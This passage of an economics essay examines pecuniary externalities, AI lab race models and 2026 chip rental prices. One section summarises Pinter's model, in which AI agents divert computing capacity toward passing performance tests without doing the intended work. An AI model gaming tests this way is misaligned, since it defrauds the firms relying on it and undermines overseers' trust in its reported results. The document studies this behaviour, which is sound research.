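The theorems hold even when a dollar's value differs only slightly between traders, and they do not show how large the difference is. Magill and Shafer wrote in 1991 that the size of the distortion is what matters for policy, and that they knew of no estimates. Some later work has tried to measure it. *Risk Sharing Externalities* examines entrepreneurs who can insure against bad shocks but often choose not to because the insurance is expensive. It is expensive because the same shocks hurt the consumers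 who would provide it. When entrepreneurs take more risk, consumers' incomes become less stable and insurance becomes even more expensive. The paper finds that this feedback is large enough to matter and that entrepreneurs take too much risk. This evidence covers only one kind of friction and does not include an estimate for the chip market.

### Unequal valuations and borrowing limits

Economists became more interested in these effects after the 2008 financial crisis, when falling asset prices forced banks and other firms to sell, which pushed prices down further. *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions* (Dávila and Korinek, 2016 working paper, published in a journal in 2018) shows that such episodes can involve two separate problems. Some price changes move money between people who value it differently, as in the example of the lab and the chip owner. Others change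 how much firms can borrow.

Suppose a chip-rental firm owns 1,000 chips worth $20,000 each and can borrow up to half their value, or $10 million. The firm has borrowed the full amount when other owners start selling and the price of a chip falls to $18,000. Its borrowing limit drops to $9 million, so it has to repay $1 million at once. It cancels a project that would have cost $1 million and earned $1.3 million. The firm has sold no chips, so no buyer has gained at its expense, and nobody receives the $0.3 million the project would have made.

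If the firm sells chips to raise the money, the price falls further and other firms' limits tighten too. If it had borrowed less, it would have had less need to sell, and the price would have fallen less, which would have helped the other firms. Since each firm takes the price as given when it borrows, it ignores this benefit to others, and firms as a group borrow too much.

Dávila and Korinek distinguish distributive externalities, which work through unequal valuations, from collateral externalities, which work through borrowing limits. They show that the size and direction of each depend on the product of three quantities.

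| | Unequal valuations | Borrowing limits |
|---|---|---|
| What matters | How differently the two sides value a dollar; how much each side buys or sells; how far the price moves | How much a firm would gain from borrowing more; how far its limit depends on the price; how far the price moves |
| Do gains and losses cancel in cash? | Yes | Generally not |
| Direction of the error | Too much or too little borrowing | Generally too much borrowing |
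| Effect on investment | Too much or too little | Too much or too little |

If any of the three quantities is zero, that effect does no harm. The direction of the effect from unequal valuations is hard to predict because a firm can switch between buying and selling. When the price of chips rises, a firm that is short of cash gains if it must sell its chips but loses if it is still buying them. Dávila and Korinek summarise this unpredictability as "anything goes". They give an example in which a modest change in productivity turns borrowers from sellers into buyers, and the best policy changes from discouraging their borrowing to encouraging it.

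They also warn that a sharp fall in prices does not prove inefficiency. If traders have fully insured one another beforehand and their borrowing limits do not depend on market prices, the outcome is constrained efficient however far prices fall. A market can also be inefficient without any forced sales. A 40 per cent jump in chip rents would not prove inefficiency either, because one cannot tell from the size of a price change who was insured or who had reached a borrowing limit.

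The 1986 case of missing insurance falls under unequal valuations. Dávila and Korinek group borrowing limits with a wider class of constraints that depend on what everyone else does, including those that arise because a lender or insurer cannot observe someone's effort. They refer readers to Greenwald and Stiglitz for more examples of such constraints.

### An application to AI investment

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, uses this theory to ask whether firms invest too much in AI. The paper studies AI agents inside firms rather than rivalry between labs, but its model shows how an ordinary change in wages can itself be costly.

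In the model, firms install computing capacity for AI agents to use. Each agent divides its capacity between pursuing the firm's profit and pursuing a score that its owner does not value, such as a pass on a performance test earned without doing the intended work. When all firms install more capacity, they compete for a fixed number of workers and wages rise. Useful AI work needs those workers, so it becomes less profitable, and the agents divert more capacity to the score. The loss comes from this extra diversion, which no single investor takes into account because each treats wages as given. Pinter notes that the higher wages themselves only transfer money from owners to workers.

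The model also includes harms that do not come from wages. Diversion raises the chance of an accident, which would hurt every firm directly, and the prospect of one also makes useful work less attractive to the agents. With all of these effects together, firms in Pinter's numerical example install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best. If firms must hire their workers before the agents decide what to do, the wage effect disappears but the effects of the shared risk remain. Overinvestment in such a model therefore does not by itself show that prices are the cause.

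Adding a second industry can reverse the result. Suppose one industry makes software, another makes devices, and people use the two together. More AI capacity in the device industry makes software relatively scarce, so its price rises and the agents in the software industry go back to useful work. In Pinter's example, this outweighs the extra diversion among the device makers, so a small increase in their capacity makes people better off. A charge on AI capacity then helps if it falls on the software industry but does harm if it falls on the device industry.

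Pinter also finds that firms' spending more on checking their agents does not always help. If all firms do so, useful output rises and wages rise with it, which offsets part of the benefit. To gauge the magnitudes, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers implied fairly little diversion and little amplification from the shared risk for now. Pinter presents this exercise as exploratory, and it is weak evidence about real firms.

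### What the 1986 result assumes

Greenwald and Stiglitz keep the standard view's assumptions that firms and households take prices as given and that supply equals demand, with all profits staying within the economy.

The market for AI chips doesn't perfectly fit the assumptions that buyers take prices as given and that supply meets demand at the going price. A few large companies buy much of the supply, and some customers have to wait for chips. These departures don't support the standard view, which makes the same assumptions, and Greenwald and Stiglitz list monopoly among the distortions that make price effects matter for welfare. But nobody can calculate the right tax simply by putting figures for chips into Π − *B*.

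Most of their examples also contain only one friction. They expect economies with several to be inefficient too, but acknowledge that the simple policy advice would no longer apply. A subsidy that improves the quality of workers might also raise rents for firms that cannot insure against them, and a government would have to estimate the combined effect. They suggest that one effect will sometimes be large enough to outweigh the others, and suspect that this would be true of the fall in accidents from a tax on alcohol.

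In a footnote, Greenwald and Stiglitz add that they ignore the political process by which a government would adopt such taxes, so critics may say they have not shown that an improvement is "actually possible". Holcombe and Sobel make this kind of criticism when they complain that politicians do not distinguish price effects from pollution. Their criticism does not challenge the mathematics, but a legislature that cannot tell a harmful price change from a harmless one may well tax the wrong thing.

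## The view that the harm comes from the race and not from prices

Economists on both sides of the argument over prices agree that pollution needs a remedy. Some who study AI think the harm from frontier labs is much closer to pollution than to a rise in rents. On this view, labs hurry because the first to build a very capable model may win much of the market, and hurrying raises the chance of a catastrophe that would harm everyone. This danger would remain even if the cost of renting chips never changed.

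*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of this added risk that falls on others. It is a technological externality, because a greater chance of disaster makes people worse off whatever prices they face. A defender of the standard view can accept intervention against it as easily as intervention against smoke, and support charging labs for the danger or limiting it while leaving chip rents alone.

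### Early models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The number *e* measures how much the teams mind losing. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

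If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1 (full safety). If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. The risk grows with the number of teams because a team's own recklessness matters to it only if it wins, and it is less likely to win against more rivals. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, their risk rises to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival cuts its safety to stay ahead.

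In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe a collective action problem in which companies may all prefer a careful industry, but none wants to be the only careful company. They argue that companies cooperate more easily when they trust one another, gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if everybody cheats. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by cheating alone. They concede that coming first may not be worth much in AI, since latecomers can copy the leader's research. Companies would then have less reason to hurry.

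### Gan's model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a numerical model of the race in November 2026. Three identical labs each divide their compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed they put 50 per cent into capability research, 5 per cent into safety and 45 per cent into serving customers. The safety share is fixed, so any extra capability research takes compute away from serving customers. Each lab's total compute doubles every six months regardless of how the lab uses it.

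The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Research speeds up during this period because better models help with it. But quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles its pace, and a lab that slows down has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. Halving the share of compute used for research from 50 to 25 per cent therefore lengthens the period only from 18 months to about 22.

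At each moment there is some hazard, a monthly rate at which a catastrophe such as losing control of an AI system would occur:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *F* is the capability of the lab's best model, *S* is its stock of safety knowledge and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of having such a model in use. The term containing speed is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64 per cent.

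Slowing down gives a lab more knowledge at each stage but also more months of exposure. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge matters more. If safety research taught nothing, delay would only add exposure, so neither racing labs nor a rule binding all labs would slow development.

At the end of the takeoff period, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value, and the three labs share the other half equally. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, up from 33 per cent if all three arrive together. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

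Suppose all three labs are racing at full speed and one could arrive a month earlier by doing slightly more research. Gan's formulas imply roughly the following changes, as percentages of one lab's expected value.

| | The lab that speeds up | Each of its two rivals | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting paid sooner | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Chance of winning the prize | +2.5 | −1.25 | 0 |
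| Risk of catastrophe | −2.75 | −2.75 | −8.25 |
| Total | 0 | −4 | −8 |

The changes in the chance of winning cancel out, much as buyers' losses cancel against sellers' gains when a price changes, but the changes in risk do not. The lab that speeds up just breaks even, so it has no reason to slow down, even though its rivals each lose 4 per cent. A lab will accept a month's delay only if the delay cuts the industry's hazard by at least 8.25 percentage points. If a common rule slowed all three labs, no lab's odds of winning would change, and a month's delay would be worthwhile for the labs as a group if it cut the hazard by just 0.25 points.

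Gan then removes the contest and the hazard externality separately to see how much each contributes. Gan removes the contest by awarding the prize by lottery, regardless of who arrives first, and removes the hazard externality by making each lab count all the damage its research does to the three labs.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
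| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Hazard externality but no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest but no hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

(Gan does not report the 37 months, which follow from the paper's formula for arrival dates.)

Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, removing the contest closes only 39 per cent of the original gap, and the average over the two orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A racing lab ignores two-thirds of the damage it does, so every gain from speed, including better odds of the prize, weighs three times as heavily in its decision as it would if it counted all the damage.

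### How much the numbers can bear

These figures describe a scenario with assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios and policy proposals. Nobody has measured how strongly a head start affects a lab's chance of leading the market, so Gan set the strength of this effect to make racing labs spend half their compute on research. Impatience and the hazard externality could explain only 0.75 of the 8.25 points, so in the model the contest accounts for the other 7.5. Gan acknowledges that this split comes largely from choosing one half as the target.

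The contest also matters less if the danger is smaller. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent. Removing the contest then closes 69 per cent of the gap if done first and 20 per cent if done second. The average is 44 per cent, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. If the starting chance is below about 12 per cent, the model can explain why labs spend half their compute on research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, but argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

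The common rule is also extreme, because it would nearly stop capability research for almost six years. If the rule is allowed to delay arrival by no more than a year, its best result is a 30-month takeoff period with a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a delay much longer than the six weeks Anthropic announced in November.

The labs in Gan's model care only about what they will be worth at the end, so the model leaves out what customers gain from using better AI in the meantime. Under the common rule, customers would receive almost 95 per cent of all compute but would wait years for stronger AI. Gan notes that the model cannot show whether they would be better off, because it has no prices or demand. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), gives customers' use of compute a value that rises with the quality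 of the AI, so delay also harms them.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows why this omission matters by counting customers' gains in a model of when to release an AI system that may turn out to be unsafe. A firm ignores harm it won't have to pay for, but it also ignores benefits it can't charge for. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident would cost society $5 billion, of which the firm would pay $1 billion, and that a safe release would be worth $5 billion, of which the firm would earn $1 billion. The firm would bear a fifth of the harm and earn a fifth of the benefit, so without competitors it would choose the release date that is best for society. Competition can then make firms release too early, because being first wins customers, or too late, when each firm waits to learn from the other's release.

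Gan's calculation also omits losses to people outside the industry. The common rule is the one that would suit the three labs best. Counting the lives of everyone else could justify an even slower pace, and counting customers' gains could justify a faster one.

### Restraint, openness and the White House accord

One lab acting alone can achieve only part of what a common rule would. Gan calculates that if a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. A lab that cuts its share only to 10 per cent achieves 30 per cent of what a common rule at that level would.

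Complete openness does much better. If every lab published its capability findings at once, all of them would advance together, so there would be no race. The hazard externality would disappear as well. In the race, a lab gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears a third of the damage. With shared findings, its work would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much, so it would get a third of the benefit too. Each lab would then weigh speed against danger in the same proportion as the whole industry, and would slow to the pace of the common rule.

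Gan calls this an ideal. Labs that publish late keep a head start for as long as the delay lasts, and labs that keep some research private regain a reason to hurry. Foreign rivals could also read the findings, a possibility the model does not include.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement among six companies that provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. The accord doesn't change the labs' reasons to hurry, so the labs in the model keep racing. The audits could still reduce risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent and, still racing, put all the rest into capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. That is slightly more than it falls when one lab nearly stops its research. Adding a common rule on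 speed would reduce the risk to 4.1 per cent.

### When rivals can watch and respond

Each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share and keeps it, so no lab can reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, the level of capability that the world can handle without risk, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

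The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves by advancing together along the threshold. Which of these can last depends on the hazard of racing, averaged in a suitable way:

- If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot keep up a joint slowdown, because either would earn more by racing.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last, and it no longer makes sense for both firms to race whatever happens.
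- If it is in between, either outcome can last.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard is 0.9 and both firms would do better if both paced. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced. The same hazard and profits can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

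This leaves more room for voluntary restraint than Gan's model does, provided each firm can see what the other is doing. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of risk, pacing then lasts only if the time between development and release is short enough. Outside inspectors who report on unreleased models would help by letting rivals learn of progress sooner. Rivals' responses to Anthropic's delay will give some evidence of whether labs react to one another in this way.

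At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) opens with that exchange and examines how much trust such a slowdown would need. If each firm thinks it likely that the other will never stop, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Once each firm can learn quickly enough that the other has stopped, stopping first becomes safe again. Armstrong and his co-authors had found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model learned only how capable their rivals were and could not respond to a slowdown.

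A bigger disaster makes restraint easier in these models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues instead that the size of a catastrophe has no effect on whether a lab deploys now or waits, because the catastrophe would hurt every lab equally and so cancels out of the comparison. That reasoning fits a race in which the danger is the same whoever moves first, but not one in which the leader can reduce the danger by pausing, as in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models.

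In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that share a fixed pool of resources and divide it between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Past a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by her employer, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. According to the article, one firm's credible commitment to caution should lead its rivals to slow down. In Gan's model, the other labs also slow down when one slows sharply, but not by enough to replace a common rule.

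Gan also finds that adding labs increases the danger, although in that model each new lab brings its own compute. The modelled chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

### The reply from the price view

To race, labs have to buy chips and hire people. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months but states no price for it, so it grows eightfold during the 18-month race and almost 3,000-fold during the 69 months of the common rule. Somebody would have to pay for all those chips while labs did almost no capability research with them. If customers did not want that much computing power, rents would fall, labs would order fewer chips and the takeoff period would last even longer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* accepts that labs with idle chips would eventually build less, but assumes that this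 would happen too late to affect its comparisons.

When labs race, higher chip rents slow them down, even though the extra rent is still a transfer to the chips' owners. If a lab has a fixed research budget and chip rents rise by 40 per cent, about as much as H100 rents rose in the months to March 2026, the lab can afford only 71 per cent as many chips. In Gan's model, the pace of research depends on the square root of the compute used, so the lab's research slows by about 15 per cent.

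Scarcity can also make labs hurry. Askell and colleagues point out that if hardware or research talent becomes scarce, the company that moves first can secure it before its competitors. A lab that expects rents to rise therefore has one more reason to grow now, and the chips it secures are unavailable to rivals trying to catch up.

Even if more expensive chips slow every lab, they may not make the outcome safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the technology's arrival, but can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how many firms there are. When there are few, extra resources can leave them more to spend on safety. In that case, higher chip rents would delay the technology but make it more dangerous when it arrived.

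## Whether a lab's demand for chips and researchers does more than move money

A lab can hurt its rivals through chip rents only if it buys enough chips to affect those rents. Anthropic and OpenAI are large buyers. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that together they used only 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. With xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta included, the total is probably still below half. Some of the rest goes to smaller developers and to older kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts for Instagram users.

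These shares understate a buyer's effect on rents, because most existing chips are either used by their owners or held by other customers under long contracts, so new tenants can't rent them. A lab's share of new chips matters more. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to roughly quadruple their compute in 2026 while the world's total tripled. It estimates that OpenAI started with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic with at least 1 million, out of about 16 million worldwide. On those figures, the two labs would take about a quarter of the compute added that year.

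Anthropic rented one data centre in Memphis from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin 2026). *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson 2026) reports that Anthropic also committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda that year, two firms that rent out AI chips. Epoch AI calls OpenAI and Anthropic "the most likely culprits" for a rise of about 30 per cent in chip rents in the first months of 2026. It bases this judgement on the size and timing of their purchases, and adds that demand for freely downloadable models may also have surged.

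Only part of a lab's demand for compute comes from customers of its latest release. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic's 2026 accounts imply that serving paying customers took at most 27 to 38 per cent of its compute spending. Anthropic also buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before it uses the chips. A popular launch therefore probably affects rents more by helping the lab raise money for its next orders than by adding customer requests.

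### Chip rents in 2026

One-year H100 rents rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026, but they started from a low point. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis's index of short-term H100 rents had fallen by about 57 per cent since the second half of 2023. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year during that time, so fast growth at a leading lab does not raise rents if the supply of chips grows fast enough.

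Rents kept rising after March. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in a blog post that spot prices, which customers pay for chips without a long contract, were more than 40 per cent above a low in February. The rise was steeper for newer chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that rents for Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, rose by 48 per cent between late August and late November.

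Measures of chip rental prices disagree. In February, when Patel's spot prices were at their lowest, SemiAnalysis found one-year contract prices rising by 15 to 20 per cent within weeks. Large labs may also pay more than any index shows, because they need security for their models and many chips in one place. Google reportedly pays SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips. Patel calculates that this is about twice the spot price.

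Some rents then fell in November. *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), an article in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), reports that SpaceX cut its asking rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly 20 to 35 per cent. It also reports that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an improved version of the H100. Both reports come from a SemiAnalysis note to clients. Neither company had confirmed them when the article appeared on 27 November, and Anthropic's reason for not renewing was unclear.

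By 24 November, rents in actual transactions were below their recent peaks by 16 per cent for the H200, 9 per cent for the B200 and 24 per cent for the B300, a stronger Blackwell chip. Some soon recovered. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that H100 and H200 rents also rose in the week to 28 November. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on the same day that deployments of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. If he is right, small renters were gaining while the largest labs were still bidding up the clusters they need.

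It is unclear whether Anthropic caused the fall. The 50,000 H200s amount to about 0.3 per cent of the compute in operation a year earlier, and new tenants cannot use them until early 2027. SpaceX is offering them at about $5 an hour, below the market rent of $6.53, but part of that gap may reflect an expectation that all rents will be lower by then.

New supply is a likelier cause. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that chipmakers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. New American rules also stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia, which should send more of those chips to the United States. SemiAnalysis thinks SpaceX moved first because most of its leases are short and it wants to fill its machines before the next generation arrives.

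A shortage of credit could have pushed rents up or down. Feeley quotes Musk as writing that lenders had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centres. A rental firm that needs cash quickly may cut its rents to find tenants. But a firm that cannot borrow also builds less, which makes chips scarcer later. SpaceX had just borrowed $40 billion for chips, so a lack of credit does not explain its own price cut. The November episode is therefore better evidence that supply moves rents than that Anthropic moves them.

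### What a dollar is worth to each side

In the earlier example, Lab A's launch raised the rent of a chip-hour from $2.00 to $2.40. Lab A's rival lost $3.8 million and the chip owner gained $4.0 million, so the economy gained $0.2 million if a dollar is equally valuable to both.

Suppose instead that the rival is short of cash and cannot borrow to replace the money it loses. Each lost dollar comes out of a project that would have returned $1.30, so the rival's loss is worth $4.94 million, and the $0.2 million gain becomes a $0.94 million loss. Any return above about $1.05 per dollar turns the gain into a loss, and the threshold is even closer to $1 when the rise in rents is smaller.

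The owner may be short of cash too.

| Value of a dollar to the rival | Value of a dollar to the owner | Total effect of the rent increase |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $1.00 | +$0.20 million |
| $1.30 | $1.00 | −$0.94 million |
| $1.30 | $1.30 | +$0.26 million |
| $1.00 | $1.30 | +$1.40 million |

The bottom row is a realistic possibility. Google can easily pay its bills, but many firms that rent out chips are in financial difficulty. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes investors' worries about how much debt these young firms have taken on. When a rich lab pays more rent to an indebted chip owner, the price rise moves money to the party that needs it more. When a start-up pays more rent to Google, the money moves away from the party that needs it more.

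Some labs also rent chips to their rivals. SpaceX develops its own models but makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*. Higher rents therefore help it as an owner of chips even when they hurt it as a lab. Constantin reports that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays and mismatched chips. By renting the site out, SpaceX passed the chips to a lab that could make better use of them, much as the standard view predicts.

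Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a dollar held by a lab is worth $1.30. Investors may demand a 30 per cent return from a start-up because it will probably fail, in which case its projects are worth no more on average than anyone else's. The loss in the example arises only if the lab has good projects that lenders refuse to fund, perhaps because lenders cannot tell good projects from bad ones.

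### Borrowing limits and queues

When chips became scarce, the companies renting them out could ask for more money in advance. SemiAnalysis found smaller labs agreeing to pay more than 20 per cent up front on contracts of four years or longer, which had been unusual. A lab that agrees to this needs cash immediately to cover part of the higher rent, instead of spreading all of it over the contract.

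Suppose a small lab wants 1,000 chips for four years, or about 35 million chip-hours, and must pay a fifth of the rent in advance. At $2.00 an hour, the advance is $14 million, which is all the cash the lab has. At $2.40, the same $14 million covers the advance on only 833 chips. The lab gives up 5.8 million chip-hours because it has run out of cash, not because they are worth too little to it. If each is worth $3.00 to the lab and $2.40 to whoever rents it instead, the economy loses 60 cents per chip-hour, or $3.5 million in total. The envelope theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the lab could rent as many chips as it wanted.

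Big labs' orders can also loosen borrowing limits. SemiAnalysis notes that a rental firm with a five-year contract from a frontier lab can borrow on good terms, because lenders know where the repayments will come from. Some of that borrowing pays for data centres that would not otherwise exist, and smaller customers may eventually rent space in them.

Falling rents have the reverse effect. On the day of SemiAnalysis's November note, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two large rental firms, each fell 11 per cent. Feeley argues that the chips such firms have pledged as security lose value faster than the firms repay their loans. If lenders then demand repayment, owners, like the chip-rental firm in the earlier example, may have to cancel good projects. A large lab that suddenly rented fewer chips could therefore also do harm by pushing rents down.

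Rents also do not always rise enough to match supply with demand. Firms that rent chips by the hour usually set a fixed price and seldom change it, according to SemiAnalysis. When every chip is in use, the next customer gets nothing. Suppose Lab A rents the last 100,000 chip-hours at a fixed $2.00 each and values them at $2.40, while a smaller customer who values them at $3.00 arrives too late. The economy is $60,000 poorer than if the smaller customer had come first. The owner receives $200,000 in either case, so no gain to a seller offsets the loss.

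This harm comes through a queue rather than a price, so it is not strictly a pecuniary externality. In Greenwald and Stiglitz's model, it would belong in *z*, since waiting for a chip is much like waiting for a job.

Many buyers were queuing for chips in early 2026. SemiAnalysis tried to rent as few as 64 H100s or H200s and found half the providers sold out. Customers who were already renting chips by the hour would not give them up, and other buyers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. In June an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence said demand for AI compute was at least five times supply, according to Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026). Taken literally, that would mean rents were still far below the level at which demand would match supply.

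Some renters divided their clusters and sublet them, which reduces the waste because a tenant who values a chip at $2.40 can pass it to someone who values it at $3.00. Higher rents also reduce the waste, which is an argument against holding them down.

### Dearer chips and safety

The market is likely to undervalue the use of chips for safety research, because most of the people the research protects pay nothing for it. Suppose a university group has a $1 million grant to rent H100s. At $1.70 an hour it can rent about 588,000 chip-hours, and at $2.35 about 426,000, or 28 per cent fewer. The group may lose its chips to a company that makes entertaining videos, even if the public would benefit more from the research. There is little evidence on how many such projects have shrunk or stopped.

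Safety teams inside labs face a similar problem even when the lab's own rents are fixed. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in its filing to investors, and states that demand for it has historically exceeded supply. Each chip that runs a safety experiment could have served a customer or helped train a stronger model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* puts safety work at about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026.

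But higher rents also slow research that makes AI more dangerous. Suppose the cash-short rival in the example is careless, and each hour of its computing does $1 more harm to outsiders than an hour of Lab A's. When the rival gives up a million hours, outsiders gain $1 million, and the $0.94 million loss becomes a gain of $0.06 million. So whether the price rise is harmful depends mainly on which lab gives up its chips and what it would have done with them.

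This assumes that a careless lab with fewer chips does less harm. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask when that is true. In their model, competing labs buy compute and divide it between performance, which raises their chance of winning, and safety. A lab that puts *X*ₚ into performance and *X*ₛ into safety achieves

performance: *p* = *B* *X*ₚ^*β*

safety: *s* = *A* *X*ₛ^*α* / *p*^*θ*

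The lab avoids causing a disaster with probability *s*/(1 + *s*). The exponents *α* and *β* describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and *θ* describes how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. *A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is at each task.

If a lab doubles both uses of compute, its *s* changes by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*). More compute therefore makes the lab safer if *θ* is below *α*/*β* and more dangerous if it is above. Jensen and colleagues find that when two labs are identical, more expensive chips make a disaster less likely only if *θ* is above this same threshold.

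Suppose, for example, that *α* and *β* are both ½, so the threshold is 1, that each lab starts with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, and that higher prices halve both uses of compute. That chance rises to 85 per cent if *θ* is 2 and falls to 77 per cent if *θ* is ½. Nobody knows the right value of *θ* for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does.

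In practice, labs do not all pay the same rent for compute. When rents rise, a lab with a long contract in effect gets a discount. In the model, a sufficiently large price advantage makes disaster very unlikely, because the favoured lab no longer has to worry about its rival and can spend freely on safety. A smaller advantage often makes matters worse, because the favoured lab buys more compute and puts much of it into performance, but still faces a competitor close behind.

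In the model, whether it is safer for the more cautious lab to have the cheaper chips depends on why that lab is cautious. If it thinks safety is hard to achieve and its rival thinks it is easy, it is safer for the cautious lab to have them, provided that the two disagree enough and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the lab is cautious because it would lose more from a disaster, it is often safer for the careless lab to have them, because a careless lab that falls behind gives up more safety to catch up than a cautious one would.

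Jensen and colleagues solved the model on a computer for many combinations of values and checked that each pattern held, but they did not prove these results. They also assume that the prize for winning is fixed and that labs cannot drop out, though very high rents could keep some labs out. Patel argues that if AI could do the work of a human software engineer, the rent of an H100 might rise to 15 times its current level, and newcomers without revenue could not compete for chips. That would be an improvement in Gan's model of the race, because fewer labs mean less danger there, but Patel worries about the concentration of power.

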